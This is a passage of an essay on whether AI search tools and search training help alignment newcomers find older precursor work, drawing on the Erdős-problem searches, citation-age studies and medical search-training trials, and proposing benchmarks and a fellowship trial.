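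More recent models also cite older papers than language-processing researchers do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had six models fill in missing citations in 1,746 conference papers from 2025. In sentences that disagreed with earlier work or presented it as a competitor, the papers' authors cited work that was 2.25 years old on average, and the models cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than that. The models' citations were therefore only about four to six years old on average, so their preference for older work is too small to lead a researcher to a paper from 1997.

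Liu and colleagues found that human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author 7% to 10% of the time, while the models cited those same people at most 1.6% of the time. The tools might therefore help a newcomer who has read mainly what one mentor's circle publishes to find other people's work. Those people may still belong to the same field, though. The researchers could also trace a co-author connection for only about a quarter of the human citations.

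In these experiments the models mostly worked from memory. A tool that searches an index can find papers its model has never seen, but the model still writes the queries and judges the results.

### Does a recent date help a paper?

Some tools favour recent papers on purpose, as Ai2's Paper Finder does in its final ranking. A language model may also favour them without being told to. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 web passages for each of 129 queries. They then added invented dates to the ranked passages, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank them again. The average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years newer in the second ranking, depending on the model.

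This change is smaller than it sounds. If ten passages are 4.8 years newer on average, the total is 48 years, and a single passage could account for all of it by rising from 58th place into the top ten. The measure also exaggerates the bias because the top ten start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that enters the group makes it newer, even if it got there by chance.

In a second test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages and labelled the one a model had preferred as from 1980 and the other as from 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. Given these tests, the models, which all date from 2023 or 2024, probably have some bias towards new dates. It's less clear how much this matters for papers or for newer models. A real paper from 1985 also differs from a new one in its vocabulary and examples, which may hurt its ranking more than the date does.

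### People forget old papers too

Human authors are a weak standard for judging whether a tool neglects old work, because they mostly cite recent papers themselves. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 language-processing papers. About 62% of the papers they cited were from the previous five years, and only 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited papers rose from 1990 to 2014 and has fallen since. Researchers call this neglect of older work "citation amnesia".

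*Citation Amnesia* (2024) compared 20 fields and found that citation of older work had declined unusually sharply in language processing. The share of the field's citations going to papers over ten years old had fallen by 12.8% from its 2015 peak, compared with a 2.2% fall from a 2019 peak in other fields.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, doubt that language-processing researchers are especially prone to overlooking older work. They studied about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields and found the same shift toward recent references throughout AI, where the average age of references fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under seven in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly these fields produce new work.

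If the number of papers published each year doubles every four years, only about 18% of all existing papers are more than ten years old (2^(−10/4)). Someone who picked references at random would then cite about as much old work as language-processing authors do. The four-year doubling time is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that a low share of old references needn't mean people are ignoring old papers.

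At 17%, a list of 40 references includes about seven papers over ten years old. Whatever the cause, a newcomer or an AI tool following citations from recent work will find few routes to older work.

Old references also don't guarantee that authors have looked in the right field. About a fifth of the references in *AI safety via debate* were at least 12 years old, so the paper does well by this measure, but it left out research on argumentation.

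### Ten "open" problems with published answers

The best evidence that AI tools can find old, obscure work comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems in papers scattered over decades. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had always found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. On his site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found it.

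In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI ran GPT-5 on every problem marked open. They describe the search in a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave the model a link to each problem's page, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They used the same instructions for every problem and gave no hints about search terms.

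GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. One solution was in a 1984 paper that covered a broader class of functions and didn't mention Erdős or his problem. Another was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and a published review of the paper had missed the comment. Most of the work behind that solution was in a 1959 German article, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For one of the partial results, GPT-5 had to supply a short argument connecting the paper to the problem.

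Sawhney and Sellke checked the references by hand and found them generally accurate. They saw no false claims of a correct reference in GPT-5's output, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but other mathematicians can check the papers themselves.

Some of the announcements were misleading. Sellke had written that the problems were "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers made similar claims, which sounded as though the model had produced new proofs. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*) and explained that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

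Sawhney and Sellke had asked the model to find existing answers, so some critics went too far the other way when they faulted it for doing that. Olson (2025), for example, wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. In a statement quoted by Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later said that his own posts had caused unnecessary confusion and that the value lay in helping researchers navigate existing work. The model's ability to find existing answers is also the more interesting result for anyone checking prior work.

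### What the first search missed

Two months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried the 700 problems still marked open. Their agent, built on Google's Gemini, attempted to answer each problem and then checked its own work, which left 212 answers. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found that 137 had fundamental flaws, and another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Only 13 answered the intended question:

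| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Apparently new solution | 2 |
| Apparently new solution to part of a problem | 2 |
| The agent worked out a solution, and people later found one in the literature | 4 |
| The agent located a solution in the literature | 5 |

Nine of the 13 answers were therefore already available, and the agent had recognised only five of them as existing work. The mathematicians first classed up to nine solutions as new. That number fell to four as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and made further corrections after publication, and they still regard four as an upper limit. Establishing whether a solution already existed took longer than checking the proofs, which they had expected to be the hard part.

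The existing solutions were in some odd places:

| Problem | Where the solution was | Who found it there |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A 1977 paper that Erdős himself co-wrote, published before he posed the question | The agent |
| 705 | A 1999 thesis, followed by articles in a specialist journal | The agent |
| 1089 | An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that it answered Erdős | People |
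| 397 | A 2012 contest for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team | People |

People can easily mistake such an answer for a discovery, as Problem 397 shows. Its solution was among the AI solutions that drew attention in January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes many of them as low-hanging fruit.

These results also put a rough upper limit on the share of existing solutions that GPT-5 found in October. Judging by their problem numbers, all nine problems with existing solutions were on Bloom's list by the end of that month. If the October search covered them, it found at most 10 of 19 available solutions, or 53%. The true figure is probably lower, because the literature may contain more solutions that no one has found yet. Epoch AI counted 652 unsolved problems on the list in September 2026.

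Bloom, Terence Tao and others have posted failed AI searches on the problem pages as a sign that there is probably no published solution. These posts help other mathematicians, but the nine later cases are a good reason to treat a failed search as weak evidence of that.

### Why mathematics may be easier

An Erdős problem is an exact statement, so a search tool can work out whether a theorem settles it, even if the theorem is stated in unfamiliar terms. A mathematician can then check the reasoning. If the theorem does settle the problem, everyone agrees that the problem is solved.

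Alignment questions are often less precise. Two competent researchers may disagree about whether "entanglement" is the same idea as "superposition" or only a similar one, and a proof can't settle it. An earlier paper may also be useful without answering the question, because it shows that the planned experiment has a known flaw. A tool that looks for a paper answering the question could easily miss it.

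The Gemini agent gave 50 off-target answers to mathematics problems because the problems as written contained mistakes, used ambiguous terms or left out definitions. Alignment questions tend to be stated less exactly than mathematical ones, so alignment researchers should expect at least as many misunderstandings.

Mathematics could also be harder, because formulas are difficult to search for and a solution may be one line in a long paper that never mentions the problem. An old article on persuasion, by contrast, might describe its subject in ordinary words that a modern search tool handles well.

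Another example in Bubeck and colleagues is closer to what an alignment newcomer needs. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped prove that a small set of points can approximate a convex shape to within a fixed factor in each coordinate. In August 2025 he gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar results in other areas, including geometry and statistics. It pointed to a 2000 paper on optimising several goals at once, a field where researchers call such a set an "approximate Pareto set".

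The two ideas turned out to be essentially the same, although the connection had looked invented at first. Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors then used it to extend their theorem. GPT-5 had found useful work that was written in different vocabulary and came from a field the prompt hadn't named. However, the paper was seminal in its field, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would have found an obscure article. The match was also between two mathematical definitions, so alignment researchers with a precise question, such as one about encoders or debate protocols, can probably expect more from these tools than those asking what it means for an AI system to be honest.

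### A test for alignment questions

No one seems to have published a test of whether AI tools can find the older precursors of alignment ideas. Such a test would need to pair each alignment idea with an earlier work from another field that answers the same question or changes how people should ask it.

Specialists in the other fields should choose the precursors. Two of them could read a plain description of each idea, separately list the closest work they know that is at least ten years old, and agree on a short list of acceptable papers. The tool would get credit for finding any paper on that list. The test should also include some ideas that have no precursor the specialists know of, to measure how often the tool presents a loosely related paper as a match.

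Someone who hasn't seen the answers should write the main query, using alignment terms only. Two further queries would help explain any failure. For example, Dale and Saad have linked the problem of AI systems revising their values to evolutionary debunking arguments in philosophy:

| Type of query | Example |
|---|---|
| Alignment terms only | Could a model reject its trained values after learning how training produced them? |
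| Plain restatement | When does learning where a belief came from give someone a reason to drop it? |
| The other field's terms | Evolutionary debunking arguments |

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 60 pairs and a tool finds the precursor for 15 with the first type of query, 27 with the second and 48 with the third. The tool misses 12 precursors, or 20%, even with the right terms, probably because of the index, access or ranking. It finds another 33 only when the wording changes, and a plain restatement is enough for 12 of those. Results from a real set would show whether newcomers gain more from a better tool or from better search terms.

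The score should include both recall and rank, because few people read to the bottom of a long list. Suppose a tool is tested on four pairs. It ranks the precursor first, fourth and 50th in three of them and misses it in the other. Recall is 75% over the full list but only 50% in the top 20. Another common measure averages one divided by the rank, counting a missing paper as zero, which here gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/50 + 0)/4, or about 0.32. A test with 60 pairs would measure a recall of 40% to within about 12 percentage points either way, and a test with 20 pairs to within about 21.

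The researchers could measure the effect of age by using the invented dates from Fang and colleagues, but shuffling them so that chance changes in ranking don't look like a preference for new work. They would need a ranking model they can run themselves, since commercial tools don't let users change a paper's date. They should also record each precursor's citation count and whether it is open access. Otherwise, they could blame age for a failure caused by obscurity or a paywall.

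The biggest risk is choosing pairs that somebody has already linked online. Forum posts and papers already connect obvious pairs such as debate and argumentation, or sparse autoencoders and sparse coding. A deep-research tool can find such a post and copy its references, and the post may also have been in the model's training data. The tool would then score well without having made the connection itself, but a newcomer with a new idea won't have a post like that for the tool to draw on.

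Existing links could raise the score considerably. If half of the 60 pairs already have a link and the tool finds 90% of those but only 20% of the others, its overall recall is 55%, but its recall for ideas that nobody has connected to their precursors is still 20%. The Erdős results may also be somewhat inflated in this way. GPT-5 later found that page 27 of a 256-page survey already connected the 1984 paper to the problem it solved.

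The researchers should therefore search for each pair's terms together and score linked pairs separately. They can't rule out every link, because a model may have learned one from text they never see. The Gemini team faced this difficulty with problem 1089. In its recorded reasoning, the agent never opened the 1981 paper with the solution, but it mentioned the sequel many times, so the team suspected that it had reproduced a known result without crediting it.

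Instead of finding new pairs, the organisers could save time by using pairs that were linked only after a model's training ended, provided the tool can't open the pages that made the link. The Dale and Saad pair could be used for models trained before their paper appeared. For new pairs, 80 ideas at two hours for each of two specialists would take 320 hours, about two-thirds of one twelve-week fellowship. The organisers would also have to keep the list of new pairs private, because publishing it would link them.

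## Does teaching people to search change what they do?

Knowing another field's terms helps newcomers only if they use them to search. No alignment programme seems to have published data on whether training makes fellows search more often or find more. The closest evidence is an analysis of the grades MATS fellows get for their research plans.

The analysis is one of 31 that MATS (2026) ran on five cohorts of fellows and applicants to help redesign its selection process. The website names no author or publisher, so the attribution to MATS is based on the website's use of the programme's internal data. The analysis used rank correlations to compare plan grades with mentors' ratings and with later publications. A value of 1 means that fellows rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the measures are unrelated.

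| Cohort | Fellows compared | Plan grade and mentor rating | Plan grade and having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72–76 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 98–100 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 86–87 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With 72 fellows, even a correlation of 0.23 is hard to distinguish from zero, and the apparent decline across cohorts could also be due to chance. The website calls the correlations with publications "generally positive", but they are about zero. It recommends that MATS keep the plan, because it makes fellows think through their project, but stop using the grade as a proxy for mentors' opinions.

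None of these three measures shows whether a fellow looked for earlier work. The graders scored threat models and theories of change. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and their ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow. A paper that unknowingly repeats a 2012 result adds as much to a publication count as an original paper does.

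### Trials in medicine

Medical librarians have tested search training since at least 1989. *Educational interventions to improve literature searching skills in the health sciences* (Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2020) covers 14 studies, with a median of 42 participants. The training ranged from a single tutorial to a programme built into the curriculum. Most of it taught people to break a question into concepts, choose keywords, combine them with "and" and "or", and use a medical database such as MEDLINE.

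Most of the studies reported some improvement, but eight had no control group, so their participants may have done better partly because they were taking a similar test for the second time. Only one of the six controlled studies clearly found that trained people searched better than untrained ones. In that study, librarians taught fourth-year medical students to search MEDLINE for evidence on a clinical problem, and the trained students wrote better searches with fewer errors.

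Three of the uncontrolled studies included postgraduates, who are closer to alignment fellows:

| Participants | Training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 health sciences or medical students, some of them graduates | Individual consultations with a librarian | Written answers about keywords and search strategy |
| 13 postgraduates doing health and social care research | Online MEDLINE tutorial | Checklist of search skills |
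| 42 postgraduate dental students | Workshop with three sessions of lectures and practice | A standard test of evidence-based practice |

All three reported significant gains. The individual consultations are the most interesting for a fellowship because a research manager could offer something similar, but the study didn't report how many sessions each student had.

Only five of the 14 studies tested people again later, between one and eleven months after the training. Hirt and colleagues thought this was too little to judge lasting effects, and cite other work in which search skills declined over time. One trial, which compared online with face-to-face teaching for 55 nursing students, was mildly encouraging (*Improving nurses’ readiness for evidence-based practice in critical care units*). Skills improved in both groups and had not declined a month later, though most fellowships last longer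 than that.

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of educational interventions for improving healthcare professionals' information literacy*, were stricter and accepted only randomised trials with qualified health workers. They found ten, in which most sessions lasted one to three hours. Five of them show the range of results:

| Participants | What the trained group got | Result |
|---|---|---|
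| 800 health workers, Hong Kong | Three-hour workshop with practice and feedback | Higher scores on a written knowledge test |
| 77 hospital residents, US | Small-group discussion on top of a lecture | No clear difference in successful searches or time taken |
| 22 hospital doctors, Netherlands | Extra teaching on structuring a question | Recall about 1 point higher, with a margin of roughly 40 points either way |
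| 10 hospital residents, US | Librarians' feedback on top of a lecture | Found none of 13 relevant articles; the control group found two |
| 308 clinicians, Canada | Individual feedback on their searches | 44% of searches affected a clinical decision, against 35% in the control group |

The two smallest trials couldn't have detected even a large benefit. The Hong Kong trial was big enough, but someone can pass a written test on search operators and still not run a search before starting a project. Only the Canadian trial followed people in their real work. Its difference of nine percentage points would be worth having, but the data are consistent with anything from a three-point loss to a 19-point gain. The result also relies on clinicians' own reports of whether a search had affected a decision.

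Lee and colleagues called the evidence on knowledge and skill inconclusive, mainly because the trials reported their results incompletely. None of the trials used a validated test. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether training works, but they do suggest that a fellowship shouldn't rely on a two-hour workshop alone to build the habit.

Other studies avoid the problem by asking people how confident they feel. *Small-Scale Interventions Improving Literature Search Skills Among Resident Doctors* (Drmota, Ng and colleagues, 2025) did this before and after a two-hour workshop in an English hospital. Hirt and colleagues had excluded such studies because people's opinion of their own search skills is only weakly related to how well they search. The self-ratings of breadth that MATS collected in winter 2023–24 have the same weakness.

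Both reviews may have missed relevant trials. Four of the 14 studies in the earlier review were found only through citation chaining, web searches, other reviews' reference lists or experts. The earlier review also left out the specialist databases for education and library science, which might well contain research on teaching people to search, partly because the reviewers' institution didn't subscribe to them.

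Applying these findings to alignment takes some guesswork. Medical students learn to search a well-organised database, and alignment has no equivalent. Alignment fellows may have more to learn, but a lesson on one database would cover less of what they need.

### Learning from AI answers

Many newcomers now have an AI tool search for them. Separate experiments have compared what people learn this way with what they learn from an ordinary web search, but none involved searching for research papers.

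In spring 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer gave 91 German university students 20 minutes to find out whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024). Half used Google and half used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The students then put their notes away and wrote a recommendation to a friend. The ChatGPT group found the task easier but gave weaker reasons, averaging 1.20 points against 1.87 for the Google group. Both groups did fairly badly, since no student scored above four on a scale that went up to seven.

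Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found something similar in seven experiments with 10,462 people, published in October 2025. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants looked up a subject such as planting a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who read AI summaries spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less original advice. In another experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI-based advice as less helpful and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

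One of the experiments gave everybody the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. The summary group still did worse, so the difference wasn't only due to Google finding better material. But short advice doesn't prove shallow knowledge, because participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and some may have stopped when they had enough to finish the task. A fellow choosing a three-month project has more reason to keep reading.

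Two experiments from 2026 are more favourable to AI. In one, *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less well, but found no significant difference in either. The chatbot users spent longer on the task. A study of this size could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms.

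In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a subject that was new to most of them, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question.

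These results may conflict because the two studies had students use AI differently. Stadler and colleagues had students use a chatbot instead of a search engine. Contractor and Reyes let students add AI to their usual sources. Those students spent 10% more time reading and searching than the others and 12% less time writing. The models had also improved a lot since 2023.

How the students used AI seemed to matter too. About half of the AI users asked it mainly to explain things, and their higher test scores lasted the week. About a third had it write for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared once they had to write alone. The students chose how to use it, so the first group may already have been keener to learn.

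A newcomer who never searches by hand probably misses the knowledge that people pick up while searching. Someone who reads through 60 titles learns which words recur, which authors work together and which results come from an unfamiliar field. A finished report leaves out most of this. Without it, the newcomer would find it harder to notice that all nine papers in a report come from one field, or to think of a better query.

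Existing skills may also fade. Contractor and Reyes mention two studies of people using AI. Budzyń and colleagues saw signs that doctors became less skilled at endoscopies after routinely using AI. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without the assistant. Neither study involved literature searches, but many alignment fellows are software engineers.

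### Is the lost skill worth it?

Losing some search skill may be acceptable if a tool finds more papers. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division, and a prior-work check is meant to find earlier papers, whether or not the searcher learns anything. *The calculator analogy*, which considers this comparison for language models, describes four meta-analyses from 2025 that mostly associate using these models with better learning, though with important caveats.

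The comparison with calculators is weakest when it comes to errors. A calculator gives a complete answer, and a rough estimate will reveal most typing mistakes. But when a search tool misses the closest paper, its answer still looks complete, and the user needs some search skill to suspect that something is missing.

Whether the trade is a good one also depends on where the earlier work is. Suppose a trained person searching by hand has a 50% chance of finding the key paper if it uses familiar terms, and 30% if it uses another field's terms. Suppose an AI tool has a 60% chance in the first case but only 10% in the second when an untrained user writes the query. If the two searches succeed or fail independently, the chances are:

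| Who searches | Familiar terms | Another field's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained person by hand | 50% | 30% |
| Untrained person with the tool | 60% | 10% |
| Trained person by hand, then the tool | 80% | 37% |

With these invented rates, a newcomer who gives up hand searching for the tool gains 10 points on familiar work but loses 20 on the older work that alignment researchers tend to miss. The loss of skill would matter much less if a tool reliably suggested other fields' terms by itself. Until someone measures whether tools do this, it makes sense to teach both methods.

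### A trial that a fellowship could run

A fellowship could test whether its training works by giving it to some fellows and not others, then asking outside experts how much earlier work each group missed. The simplest way would be to train one cohort and compare it with the next, but any difference could also come from new AI tools or selection methods, since both change within months. MATS, for example, first used a centralised review of applications for its summer 2026 cohort.

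A better design would randomize by mentor within each cohort, so that everyone working with the same mentor gets the same training, and repeat this in later cohorts. Fellows in different groups would still talk over lunch, and some of the training would spread this way, which would make it look less effective than it is.

The trained group could have a two-hour session in the first week and then search the literature for their own projects with a mentor or librarian looking on. The others could spend those two hours on another skill, such as giving talks, and get the search session at the end of the trial. Both groups should have the same AI tools, or the trial would partly measure the effect of the tools.

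All fellows would write down their research question before the session. At the end, two specialists from neighbouring fields would read a plain description of each project, without knowing which group it came from, and list the closest earlier work. They would look at the paper's references only after making this list. They would count a work as missed only if it answered the question or should have changed the experiment, since omitting a background citation does little harm.

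Judging only final papers would be misleading, because a fellow who learns in week one that somebody has already done the project may drop it and never write it up. The specialists should therefore also judge the questions that fellows abandoned. This would show how many repeats the training prevented, and how many good projects fellows dropped because they mistook a loosely related paper for a precedent. Recording whether the papers fellows found changed their plans would also be useful, because training could lengthen reference lists without changing the experiments.

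If 40% of untrained fellows' projects miss something important and training halves that share, the trial would need about 80 projects per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS has around 120 fellows in a cohort, so two cohorts might be enough if most fellows have their own project, though similarities between fellows with the same mentor would somewhat increase the number of projects needed. If training only reduces the share from 40% to 30%, the trial would need about 350 projects per group, or roughly six cohorts in total.

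The study would mainly require specialists' time, which would total 640 hours if two specialists each spent two hours on each of 160 projects. Organisers could first try the scoring on 20 old papers to see whether specialists agree about what counts as missed. Yu and colleagues had to change one of their main measures after collecting their data, because most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments when asked for a second list. A pilot might have revealed this problem. Organisers should also publish their plan beforehand, as Ilic, Tepper and Misso (2011) did in *Teaching evidence based medicine literature searching skills to medical students*, so that they can't later choose the measure that makes the teaching look most effective.

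A search test with known answers would be much cheaper, but it might not predict what fellows do in their projects. At MATS, for example, scores on a programming test predicted which applicants got in, but in three cohorts they had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of those admitted. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had scored well.

The most informative result might come a year later, from the fellows' next papers. During the programme, fellows may run a check because a mentor will ask about it. MATS already tracks its alumni's papers, with 584 entries for cohorts 5 to 9, according to its *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. The same specialists could review a sample of later papers from both groups to see whether the trained fellows kept checking once nobody required it.
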